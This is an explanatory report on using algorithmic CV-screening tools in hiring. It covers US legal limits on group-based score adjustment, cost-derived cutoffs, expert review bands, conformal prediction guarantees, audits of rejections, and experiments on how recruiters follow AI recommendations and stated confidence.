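In the United States, section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 largely rules out the obvious way to fix a score that is too low for one group, which is to fit a separate correction for that group. It forbids employers to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cutoffs for them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban would also cover the group-specific cutoffs that Chouldechova proposed for criminal justice if a US employer applied them to a hiring test by race or sex.

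Before the ban, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that public employment services continue to adjust scores on a test they used to refer people to jobs. One option was to rank applicants by percentile within their own group.

The ban can apply even when an employer has statistical reasons for the adjustment. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) gives the example of a city that uses its data to set different test weights by race, with a written test counting for 75% and a field test for 25% for white candidates, and the reverse for non-white candidates. This would break the law even though the city's aims are legitimate. Measuring calibration separately for each group doesn't change anyone's score, so the ban does not prevent an employer from detecting miscalibration.

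It is less clear how far the ban reaches beyond finished test scores. In 1992, the Wisconsin Attorney General read the ban narrowly and concluded that the state could keep its "expanded certification" procedures, which let the state add candidates from under-represented groups to the list sent to a hiring manager. That opinion does not bind federal courts.

The ban does not define "employment-related test", so lawyers can dispute whether it covers a score that software calculates from a CV. An applicant who sends a CV has not sat a test in the ordinary sense, but the employer uses the score as it would a test result.

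Another dispute arises when a developer uses data on race to choose a model's weights during training, but the finished model ignores race and gives identical CVs identical scores. On a narrow reading, the developer has not adjusted any scores, because none existed until the model was finished. On a broad reading, the developer has altered the results on the basis of race, because different weights would have produced different scores.

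Choosing between finished models is also contentious. If two models are equally accurate and one rejects fewer good applicants from group B, an employer could adopt that one and score everyone by the same rule. In 2023, the EEOC encouraged this and warned that failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm considered during development could create liability. The National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the Justice Department disagreed in a June 2026 opinion, arguing that the EEOC's guidelines on unequal effects push employers into decisions based on race or sex. The opinion gives opponents an argument against choosing a model for its effect on different groups, although it is not a court ruling and does not change the statute.

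The safer repair is to change how the tool treats a job-related fact for everybody. If the tool underrates people with career breaks, the employer can refit how it scores those breaks and apply the new rule to both men and women. This may remove much of any gap between the sexes, although a US employer should still take legal advice if closing that gap is the reason for the change.

A supplier may already have adjusted its scores without telling its customers. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a survey of public statements by 18 suppliers of algorithmic assessments. The suppliers rarely disclosed how they tried to make their assessments unbiased. An employer should therefore ask the supplier to state in writing whether any score, weight or cutoff depends on a protected trait, and whether the developer used such traits in training.

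## Setting cutoffs and deciding which cases an expert must see

An employer with calibrated probabilities still has to decide what chance of success is high enough for an interview. The cutoff depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Some applications also need an expert's judgement, including some for which the tool's prediction has high confidence.

### Deriving the cutoff from costs

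An employer can make two mistakes. It can advance someone who would fail, or reject someone who would succeed. If *p* is an applicant's chance of success, the average cost of each decision is:

average cost of advancing = (1 − p) × cost of advancing a failure

average cost of rejecting = p × cost of rejecting a success

Advancing is cheaper whenever *p* is above this cutoff:

cutoff = cost of advancing a failure ÷ (cost of advancing a failure + cost of rejecting a success)

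*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the rule to Elkan. Each cost is the extra loss from making the wrong decision about an applicant instead of the right one.

Suppose the invented employer counts a wasted interview as 1 unit and losing a good applicant as 4. The cutoff is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%.

| Rule | Advanced | Failures advanced | Successes rejected | Total cost |
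|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrected probabilities, cutoff 20% | 350 | 205 | 55 | 205 + 220 = 425 |
| Raw probabilities, cutoff 20% | 600 | 420 | 20 | 420 + 80 = 500 |
| Corrected probabilities, cutoff 50% | 170 | 70 | 100 | 70 + 400 = 470 |
| Everyone advances | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

With the raw probabilities, the employer interviews 180 of the 200 applicants who would succeed, compared with 145 with the corrected ones, but its total loss is 75 units higher. The difference comes from the 250 applicants with a stated probability of 30%, whose true success rate is 14%. Interviewing them keeps 35 good applicants, which saves 140 units, but wastes 215 interviews, which loses 215 units.

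*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the rule needs calibrated probabilities, not just a ranking. An employer that always uses one cutoff can do without them by trying every possible cutoff on past applicants with known outcomes and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. In the invented pool, it would choose a raw score of 50%, which advances the same 350 people. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that a score calibrated only at the cutoff is enough for one fixed decision, but a change in the costs or the base rate moves the cutoff to another part of the scale.

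The costs of hiring mistakes change between stages. At the offer stage, a bad hire may cost four times as much as a missed good one, so the cutoff rises to 80%. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) works through the same example. If the invented employer made offers on the raw scores alone, it would hire all 60 people in the 90% group, and 15 of them would fail. Nobody reaches 80% on the corrected scores, so the employer would need more evidence, such as an interview, before hiring anyone.

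### Who sets the costs

An employer does not need to know exactly how much worse it is to lose a good applicant than to waste an interview. In the invented pool, the same 350 people advance at any cutoff between 14%, which treats losing a good applicant as six times as bad, and 25%, which treats it as three times as bad.

An employer that accepts a supplier's default cutoff also accepts, perhaps without noticing, a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Pymetrics recommended a cutoff of 0.5 to the researchers who studied its records. If its score were a probability, using that cutoff would mean treating the rejection of a good applicant and an interview with a bad one as equally bad. Bommasani and colleagues report that some Pymetrics clients instead preferred three colour-coded bands and others five tiers.

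The 4 units in the example cover only the employer's loss, such as a longer search. The rejected applicant also loses a possible job. If the employer added 3 units for that loss, the cutoff would fall to 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5%, and the 250 people in the 14% group would get interviews too.

Employers have little financial reason to count this loss because they don't bear it, but it can be very large for one person. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* describes how one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently picked up on his mental health condition. The paper also presents Creel's argument that people shut out everywhere by such a system could reasonably reject it, provided that an alternative would reduce the exclusion without much added burden, and not just shift it to other people. Whether 250 more interviews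 are a small enough burden is debatable. They would identify 35 good applicants, but the other 215 would give up their time for an unsuccessful interview.

The consequences of errors may also differ between jobs, so the same formula gives a separate cutoff for each. A post that has been vacant for six months justifies a lower cutoff than one with 2,000 applicants.

### When interview places are limited

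If 350 people pass the cutoff but the employer has only 100 interview places, it has to rank the applicants and take the top 100. These are all 60 from the highest group and 40 of the 110 in the next, and correcting the probabilities does not change this list.

The corrected figures are still useful for planning. They predict 65 successes among the 100 interviewees, while the raw figures predict 82. They also show what one more place would be worth:

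saving from one more interview = p × cost of rejecting a success − (1 − p) × cost of advancing a failure

The next person on the list has a 50% chance, so another place would save 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 units, and the recruiter has good reason to ask for more places. The saving falls to 0.25 units in the 25% group and becomes a loss of 0.3 units in the 14% group. An employer with 500 places should therefore leave 150 of them empty, which the recruiter could not work out from a ranking alone.

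Calibration matters even more when several jobs share the same interviewers. Allocating interview slots by stated score would treat two applicants at 50% as equals, even if adjusting for each job's base rate would put one at 23% and the other at 71%, as in the example based on Sood's data.

The tool may also be unable to identify which 40 of the 110 people deserve the last places. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) develops ranking methods that can leave a pair unordered. The user chooses what share of pairs the method must order, because it is hard to quantify the harm of leaving one pair undecided. An employer could then ask an expert to choose among the people the tool cannot separate, or could draw lots.

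### Advance, review or reject

With a single cutoff, the employer must either advance or reject every applicant. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises conventional cost-based methods for having no way to abstain when a prediction is too uncertain. Under a three-way rule, the employer advances applicants with high probabilities, rejects those with low ones and sends the rest to an expert.

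The costs determine where the review band begins and ends. Suppose that reading a file closely costs 0.1 units, and that the expert is right about 80% of the people who would succeed and 80% of those who would fail. Then:

average cost of review = 0.1 + (p × 0.2 × 4) + ((1 − p) × 0.2 × 1) = 0.3 + 0.6p

Expert review is cheaper than rejection when *p* is above about 9%, and cheaper than an immediate interview when *p* is below about 44%. The employer should therefore interview the top 170 applicants, reject the bottom 400 and have the expert read the 430 files in between. This reduces the total cost from 425 to 327 units. The review band lies around the 20% cutoff rather than around 50% because an applicant with a 50% chance, though the hardest to predict, is clearly worth interviewing.

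This result depends heavily on the expert's accuracy. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the band would shrink to between 18% and 23%, where the pool has no applicants, and the employer would do better without any review. The calculation also assumes that the expert is equally accurate at every score, which is optimistic if the expert sees only the facts the tool has already used. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that human review is "not a cost-free oracle" and is weak evidence of safety unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

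### The risk-coverage curve

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines the two quantities that researchers usually use to judge a tool that can abstain. Coverage is the share of cases that the tool decides. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which is often the error rate. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the tool defers more cases, starting with the least confident.

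Suppose the hypothetical tool predicts whichever outcome is more likely, and predicts success when the two are equally likely. Its confidence is 95% for an applicant with a 5% chance of success, and 75% for an applicant with a 25% or 75% chance.

| Lowest confidence at which the tool decides | Coverage | Rejected | Advanced | Errors | Error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 40% | 400 | 0 | 20 | 5.0% |
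| 86% | 65% | 650 | 0 | 55 | 8.5% |
| 75% | 89% | 830 | 60 | 115 | 12.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 830 | 170 | 170 | 17.0% |

At 65% coverage, all of the tool's decisions are rejections. Its error rate is only 8.5%, but those errors are 55 of the 200 applicants who would have succeeded. Most applicants fail, so the tool is most confident when it predicts failure. A supplier that offers to automate only the confident cases may therefore be offering to automate only rejections. The employer should ask for separate error rates for rejections and advances, or for a curve that weights each error by how serious it is.

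Suppliers may also quote the area under the curve, where lower is better. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that its definition gives slightly larger values than another in use, and that pooling predictions from models with different corrections can change the area noticeably. Areas from two suppliers may therefore not be comparable.

### Deferring to an expert who is likelier to be right

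Sending a difficult case to an expert does no good if the expert finds it just as difficult. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, compare the two directly. When both kinds of error cost the same, their rule is:

defer if the expert's chance of being right about this case ≥ the tool's chance of being right

Older methods, dating back to Chow's work in 1970, assign a fixed penalty to deferral, so they defer whenever the tool's confidence is below a fixed level. Suppose the tool judges 60% of recent graduates correctly and the expert 55%, because their CVs contain so little. A rule that defers below 80% confidence would send the graduates to the expert and make decisions worse. Among designers, the tool might be right 85% of the time and the expert 95%, because the expert can look at their portfolios. The fixed rule would leave the designers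 to the tool, while Mozannar and Sontag's rule would send them to the expert and keep the graduates with the tool.

A model can learn such a rule if the developer adds "defer" to its possible answers and rewards that answer in training cases where the expert was right. The model then learns to predict and to defer at the same time, which lets it specialise. The paper illustrates this with two groups of cases, a model too simple to fit both, and an expert who judges the larger group perfectly. A model trained on both groups without accounting for the expert fits neither, but one trained with deferral can learn the smaller group and leave the larger to the expert.

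Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, where researchers had the right answer for every case. A hiring version needs both the expert's judgement and the later outcome for the same applicants. Because of selective labels, few employers will have enough such records to train a model. The rest can still apply the idea by hand, by comparing the tool's record with the expert's for a few broad kinds of applicant.

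### Queues and unchecked answers

Experts also run out of time. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a system in which each deferred case joins a queue and delays the others. The best policy is to defer when:

cost of a wrong answer × chance that the answer is wrong > cost of adding a case to the queue

The cutoff for expert review depends on the backlog, and when the queue is full the system has to accept the model's answer. Two applicants with the same score could then be treated differently because one applied in a busy week. An employer can avoid this by letting applications wait until someone has time to read them.

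The study also describes a problem for any system that learns from expert reviews. Nobody checks the answers that the system accepts, so if it overestimates the model's accuracy early on, it can stop requesting the reviews that would have corrected the estimate. The proposed algorithm avoids this by using the low end of the plausible range for the model's accuracy at each confidence level until it has enough reviews to narrow the range. Saketos and colleagues tested it on maths and medical questions and assumed that the experts are always right, which no employer can assume about recruiters. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes that experts' accuracy and availability vary with workload and fatigue.

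### What conformal prediction guarantees

Some suppliers may offer a statistical guarantee in place of a confidence score. Conformal prediction produces a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The common version works like this:

1. Take past applicants with known outcomes whose records did not train the tool.
2. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to what actually happened.
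3. Sort these values and find the one at position 0.9 × (number of applicants + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new applicant, list every outcome for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than that value.

If the invented pool of 1,000 supplies the past records, with corrected probabilities, the value at position 901 is 0.75. The list for a new applicant therefore includes any outcome with a probability of at least 25%. This is the result for a second pool exactly like the first:

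| Corrected probability | Applicants | Outcomes listed | Lists containing the true outcome |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 5% | 400 | Fail | 380 (95%) |
| 14% | 250 | Fail | 215 (86%) |
| 25%, 50% or 75% | 350 | Succeed or fail | 350 (100%) |
| All | 1,000 | | 945 (94.5%) |

The lists are right for 94.5% of applicants, which meets the method's guarantee of at least 90%. But all 55 mistakes involve people who would succeed, so the lists are right for only 145 of the 200 people in that group, or 72.5%.

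The promise holds only on average over all applicants. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They explain that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 95% for every individual unless its forecasts are too wide to be useful. In hiring, such forecasts would roughly mean answering "succeed or fail" for nearly everyone. Guaranteeing 95% for every subgroup with at least 10% of patients is hardly easier. The obvious way is to make forecasts that are right 99.5% of the time overall, and they prove that no method can provide the same guarantee with much narrower forecasts.

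The 90% is also an average over possible sets of past records, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky set can give poor coverage. With only 30 past outcomes, there is about a 15% chance the true coverage is below 85%. The guarantee also does not hold if new applicants differ systematically from past ones.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that applied researchers sometimes misread the guarantee as applying to each individual. They add that a list does not show how credible each item on it is, while a calibrated probability translates directly into a decision. In the invented pool, for example, applicants with a 25% chance and a 75% chance get the same list.

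Average accuracy is least reliable as a guide to the people an employer selects. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show this with a search for HIV drugs in which 3% of the compounds tested worked. Conformal prediction was right about 90% of all the compounds, the rate it was designed to guarantee, but about 80% of those it marked as working did not work. Their alternative controls the average share of mistakes on the shortlist. In hiring, it would calculate how surprising each applicant's score would be for an unqualified person and set the cutoff from all these values together.

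They tried the method on 215 public recruitment records, counting applicants as qualified if they had received a job offer. On average, the share of unqualified people on the shortlist stayed within the chosen limit. At a 20% limit, two of the three versions also found nearly all the qualified applicants, although this was an easy dataset. In the invented pool, a 20% limit would usually leave the shortlist empty because even the best group has a 25% failure rate. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) extends the approach to applicants who arrive one at a time and go on either a shortlist or a waiting list. On another public dataset, the extended method kept the share of mistakes near its 20% target.

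Jin and Candès also suggest reversing the method to limit the share of qualified people among those rejected, which is closer to what applicants care about. In the invented pool, a 10% limit would let the employer reject at most the two lowest groups, in which 8.5% of applicants would succeed. With a 5% limit, it could reject only the lowest group. The method still requires past and present applicants to be alike, and Jin and Candès caution that last year's recorded candidates may have been more competent than average.

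### Why confident rejections need checking too

In the invented pool, the review band gives the expert a chance to select 80 candidates in the 14% and 25% groups who would succeed if hired. The 20 such candidates in the 5% group never reach the expert. A calibrated tool will make such errors at the rate its scores indicate, and some causes of error make it overconfident.

Errors can occur during parsing, the fact-extraction step that Punzi and colleagues place before scoring. If the parser drops the column of a CV that lists ten years of work, the scoring model receives a record showing no experience and may correctly predict that such an applicant would fail. Masking details and calculating rank entropy would not reveal the problem, because every altered copy lacks the same ten years.

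An expert should also see applicants with unusual careers. Nair and colleagues note that someone with a non-traditional background is less likely to rank highly. For example, a former army medic who applies to run a hospital's supplies may have every skill the job needs but none of the job titles the tool has learned to look for.

Lowering the cutoff is an inefficient way to reach these people, because it also admits everyone ranked above them. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, compared ordinary one-step screening with a procedure in which AI agents representing the employer and the candidate exchange evidence before deciding. They used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 600 constructed pairs of CVs and jobs. Even when the two procedures passed similar numbers of applications, they passed different ones, and no cutoff on the one-step scores recovered those that the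 two-agent procedure consistently chose. The experiment didn't measure outcomes, so it cannot show which choices were better, but it does show that which applicants pass can depend on the procedure in a way that changing the cutoff cannot fix.

People who look further down a ranking find applicants they want. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on hiring with fewer applications, in which employers shortlisted 18% to 31% of applicants from the bottom half.

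### Routing rules

The employer therefore needs rules that look at more than the score. For the invented employer they might be:

| What the employer finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| The parser extracted no work history, or the CV is in a language the tool handles badly | A recruiter reads the original file before anyone uses the score |
| The tool reports that a mandatory qualification is missing | A recruiter checks the original file for it |
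| The score crosses the cutoff when the employer reruns or reformats the CV | An expert reviews the application |
| Corrected probability above 44% | Interview |
| Corrected probability from 9% to 44% | An expert reviews the application |
| Corrected probability below 9% | Rejection, with a random sample going to an expert |

The first three rules take priority over the others. Roy and colleagues recommend that the organisation also specify who may correct an assessment and who may approve an exception. In their design, a recruiter can ask for an explanation, but only a designated administrator can authorise an exception to the screening rules. The system stores each assessment with the rules in force at the time, so a reviewer can later see why an applicant was turned down.

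### A random audit of rejections

A random sample can uncover errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. If a share *w* of rejections is wrong, and reviewers recognise every wrongful rejection they read, then:

chance of finding at least one in n files = 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

If 5% of rejections are wrong, an employer who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one must check enough files, n, that (0.95)ⁿ is no more than 0.05. The minimum is n = log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 = 58.4, so the employer must check 59 files. In the invented pool, the lowest group has this 5% rate, since 20 of its 400 people would succeed. Because the employer draws from only 400 files and reads none twice, 55 would be enough.

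| Wrongful-rejection rate | Files needed if reviewers recognise every error | Files needed if they recognise half |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The second column is probably too optimistic. A reviewer can notice a lost work history or a qualification that the tool missed in a file, but finding out how rejected applicants would have done requires advancing some of them by lottery. Reviewers can also flag errors that aren't there, so a second reviewer should confirm each one. Mixing in some files that the tool advanced, and hiding the scores, makes it harder for reviewers to simply agree with the tool.

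If 59 files contain no errors, the employer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If one file contains an error, the Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 9%, so the employer knows that errors occur but has only a rough idea of how often. Estimating a rate near 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 files, which the employer could collect over several pools.

The audit adds little loss by comparison. With the 80% accurate expert from the three-way rule, the expected loss is 0.33 units for reviewing someone with a 5% chance and 0.20 for rejecting her outright, so 59 reviews add about 8 units to a total of 327. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2020) makes human oversight of a tool's decisions a permanent stage after launch, because a model that was fair at first can become unfair as it learns from new data.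 For the same reason, an employer should repeat the audit for each large pool and after every change to the tool.

A simple random sample can easily miss errors that are concentrated in a small group. If people with foreign qualifications make up 5% of rejections, a sample of 59 will include about three of them. The tool could be wrong about a third of that group without the audit finding any of those errors. An employer that suspects such a problem should draw a separate sample of 59 from that group, or read all the files if there are fewer than 59.

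## How recruiters respond to recommendations and stated confidence

The three-way rule in the last section assumed that an expert judges each file independently of the tool. But a recruiter often sees the tool's recommendation alongside the application, which can make the recruiter's decision better or worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a recommendation that is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust software even when it is more accurate than people.

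*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures the resulting errors separately, using only cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's:

over-reliance = share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switches to

under-reliance = share of the AI's right answers that the person does not switch to

Suppose a recruiter at first disagrees with the tool about 100 applicants, and the tool is right about 70 of them. She switches to the tool's answer for 40 of those 70 and keeps her own for the other 30, so her under-reliance is 30 ÷ 70 = 43%. She also switches for 15 of the 30 applicants the tool is wrong about, so her over-reliance is 15 ÷ 30 = 50%. An employer that only counted her 55 switches would not know that she had both problems.

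### Recruiters with better and worse advice

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform and paid them their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview. Dell'Acqua told them to consider only mathematical ability, and had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' mathematical skills, so every decision had a right answer.

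Each recruiter was randomly assigned a tool that was right about 75% of the time, one right about 85% of the time, one that was always right, or no tool. The instructions stated the tool's accuracy. Recruiters assessed four applications alone and eight with their tool, and learned after each whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Each tool's figure in the table is its estimated effect added to the average for recruiters without a tool.

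| Advice | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Accuracy on a 10-point scale | Seconds per application |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% tool were less accurate than those with the 75% tool because they paid less attention. The evidence that they were less accurate is weak. Recruiters with the 75% tool made the right decision one percentage point more often, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the tools had the same effect. The gap is on the border of statistical significance on a 10-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The evidence for a difference in time is much clearer.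 Recruiters with the 75% tool spent over ten seconds longer on each application, but they did not open significantly more sections of it, so they may have spent the time thinking about the same facts.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of where the mistakes came from. Overriding a yes-or-no recommendation is right only when the recommendation is wrong, so the tool's accuracy, the recruiters' accuracy and the share of advice they followed determine all four combinations:

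| In every 100 applications | 75% tool | 85% tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right advice followed | 52 | 67 |
| Right advice overridden | 23 | 18 |
| Wrong advice followed | 1 | 7 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 24 | 8 |

Small errors in the inputs would change the smallest entries a lot, but the general pattern is informative. Recruiters accepted about half of the 85% accurate tool's mistakes and hardly any of the 75% accurate tool's, which fits Dell'Acqua's explanation. The better tool's mistakes may also have been harder to spot.

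However, recruiters with the 85% tool made more than twice as many mistakes by overriding right advice as by following wrong advice. If they had copied every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than they were. Recruiters with the perfect tool knew it was right in more than 99% of cases, but they still overrode it 15% of the time, and every override was a mistake. The experiment therefore shows algorithm aversion at least as much as automation bias, and it gives employers no reason to buy a less accurate tool.

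Dell'Acqua reports that the gains from the tools varied with recruiters' experience. Among recruiters who said they had considerable experience, the 75% tool raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the 85% tool by 1.0. Among the other recruiters, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. The perfect tool raised experienced recruiters' accuracy by 10.9 points, compared with 16.8 for the others, apparently because experienced recruiters were more inclined to trust their own judgement. Most of these differences are small compared with their margins of error.

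The study is a working paper, and it used prediction programs that software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, not language models. It is also limited as evidence about ordinary hiring because it used a single criterion. A recruiter who must judge reliability or teamwork may know something the tool does not, so her overrides could be right more often.

### When close reading is worth the effort

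Dell'Acqua explains the loss of attention with a simple model. A reviewer can accept the likelier answer without further work, or pay a cost *C* to read the file closely, which in the model always reveals the right answer. A right decision is worth 1. If *P* is the chance that the applicant is suitable, given the tool's output, then:

value of accepting the likelier answer = the larger of P and 1 − P

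value of reading closely = 1 − C

Reading a file closely is therefore worthwhile only when *P* is between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.2, the reviewer closely reads the files of applicants whose *P* is between 0.2 and 0.8 and accepts the tool's answer for the rest.

A more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions if it makes a reviewer confident enough to stop reading files. Suppose half of all applicants are suitable. A useless tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of being suitable, so the reviewer reads every file and makes no mistakes. If the tool gives each applicant either 25% or 75%, she still reads every file. If it gives each applicant either 15% or 85%, she follows the tool without reading any files and is wrong 15% of the time. With a perfect tool, she again makes no mistakes.

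The full model has a continuous signal *s* from 0 to 1 and a number *a* for the tool's precision. With *b* as the base rate:

P = b × s^(a−1) ÷ [b × s^(a−1) + (1 − b) × (1 − s)^(a−1)]

When the precision *a* is 1, the signal carries no information and *P* equals the base rate. If the base rate is 50% and the signal is 0.7, a precision of 2 gives *P* = 70% and a precision of 4 gives 93%. The reviewer would read the file in the first case and skip it in the second, even though the signal is the same.

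Dell'Acqua acknowledges that effort achieves less in practice than in the model. Recruiters without a tool were right only 72% of the time. If close reading gives the right answer with probability *e*, it is worthwhile only when *e* − *C* is greater than both *P* and 1 − *P*. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time when reading closely and *C* is 0.1, close reading is worthwhile only for applicants with *P* between 30% and 70%.

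A low base rate can also discourage reading. In the invented pool, only 20% of applicants would succeed, so a reviewer whose reading effort is above 0.2 would have no reason to read anything even without a tool, because she could reject everyone unread and be right 80% of the time. This result assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which would not be true for an employer worried about losing good applicants.

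In the model, algorithm aversion also can only improve decisions, because a reviewer who underrates the tool reads more files and always finds the truth. The experiment contradicts this, since about 70% of the overrides of the 85% tool were mistakes, by the estimate above.

### Following biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would correct a tool that favoured one race. They recruited 528 members of the public in the United States, not professional recruiters, and gave them up to four screening tasks each. Every task showed five male candidates for one of 16 jobs. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth lacked the qualifications. Earlier volunteers had rated the work histories, and for each job the researchers chose the four with the most similar ratings.

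Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two from one group and one from the other, so each choice showed which group the participant favoured. The first task had no recommendations, and the others had recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. To set the moderate level, the researchers measured how often three language models favoured white candidates when matching CVs to job descriptions by cosine similarity. They also reversed the bias to favour the other group.

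| Recommendations | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants favouring white candidates, high-paid jobs | Same, low-paid jobs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
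| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Participants' choices matched moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly, and they resisted severe bias only a little. The bias also affected participants who rated the recommendations as poor. When severe bias favoured non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, they were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than without recommendations. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

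People who called the AI's recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched a common stereotype, but by 49.3% when it went against one. They may have resisted only the bias they recognised. Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

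The recommendations were easy to follow because the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to break the tie without choosing a weaker candidate. The tool never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment does not show that people would accept a clearly weaker applicant on a tool's advice. But near-ties are common in real screening. Nair and colleagues found that most candidates were indistinguishable once they allowed for uncertainty in the scores. A biased tool could favor the same group in many of those ties, even if each decision looked reasonable.

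Before screening, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair pictures or words about race with words about status. Their choices were up to 13% less stereotyped than those of people who took the test afterwards, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues discarded some tasks because of an error in the recommendation rates, leaving 1,526 for analysis. Their tool gave recommendations without scores, and they call for tests in which reviewers see a score.

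### Does showing confidence help?

A confidence score could reduce both kinds of error by showing reviewers which recommendations to doubt. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing the AI's confidence affected when people relied on the AI, but did not clearly make the decisions they reached with it more accurate. One possible reason is that cases that are hard for the software are often hard for people too. For example, a tool may report only 55% confidence in its recommendation about a graduate with a thin CV. This helps a recruiter little if her own judgement is no better.

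The stated confidence may also be wrong. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people working with a miscalibrated AI struggled to notice the problem and did not trust it significantly less than others trusted a well-calibrated one. They accepted too much advice from an overconfident AI and too little from an underconfident one, and their results were worse in both cases.

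Dell'Acqua's model suggests how this could happen in hiring. The invented tool gives each of 60 applicants a 90% chance of success, although only 75% of them would succeed. A reviewer with an effort cost of 0.2 would accept all 60, including the 15 who would fail, without reading their files. If the tool gave the correct figure of 75%, she would read every file.

People can learn to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each one, they saw which colour an AI said had the most dots and how confident it was, then judged whether its answer was correct. The numbers of dots were equal and the AI's answers were counted as right half the time, so participants could succeed only by learning what its confidence figures meant.

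| AI's stated confidence | Right judgements, trials 1–10 | Right judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

Participants who saw confidence figures that were too high or too low eventually did as well as those who saw standard ones. Participants who saw reversed confidence had much more difficulty. In the last 20 trials, 44% of them were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the other groups.

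Li and Steyvers describe what people learn with a formula of the same form as Platt scaling:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = trust + sensitivity × log-odds of stated confidence

The average starting values were 0.60 for trust and 0.69 for sensitivity, so people initially took a stated confidence of 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time. After each result, they adjust both numbers in proportion to their error:

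new trust = old trust + learning rate × (result − perceived accuracy)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a learning rate of 0.2, one wrong answer at a stated confidence of 50% would lower trust from 0.60 to 0.47, and a person would read the next stated 50% as about 62%. Sensitivity changes similarly, but not after a stated confidence of 50%, because the log-odds are zero there.

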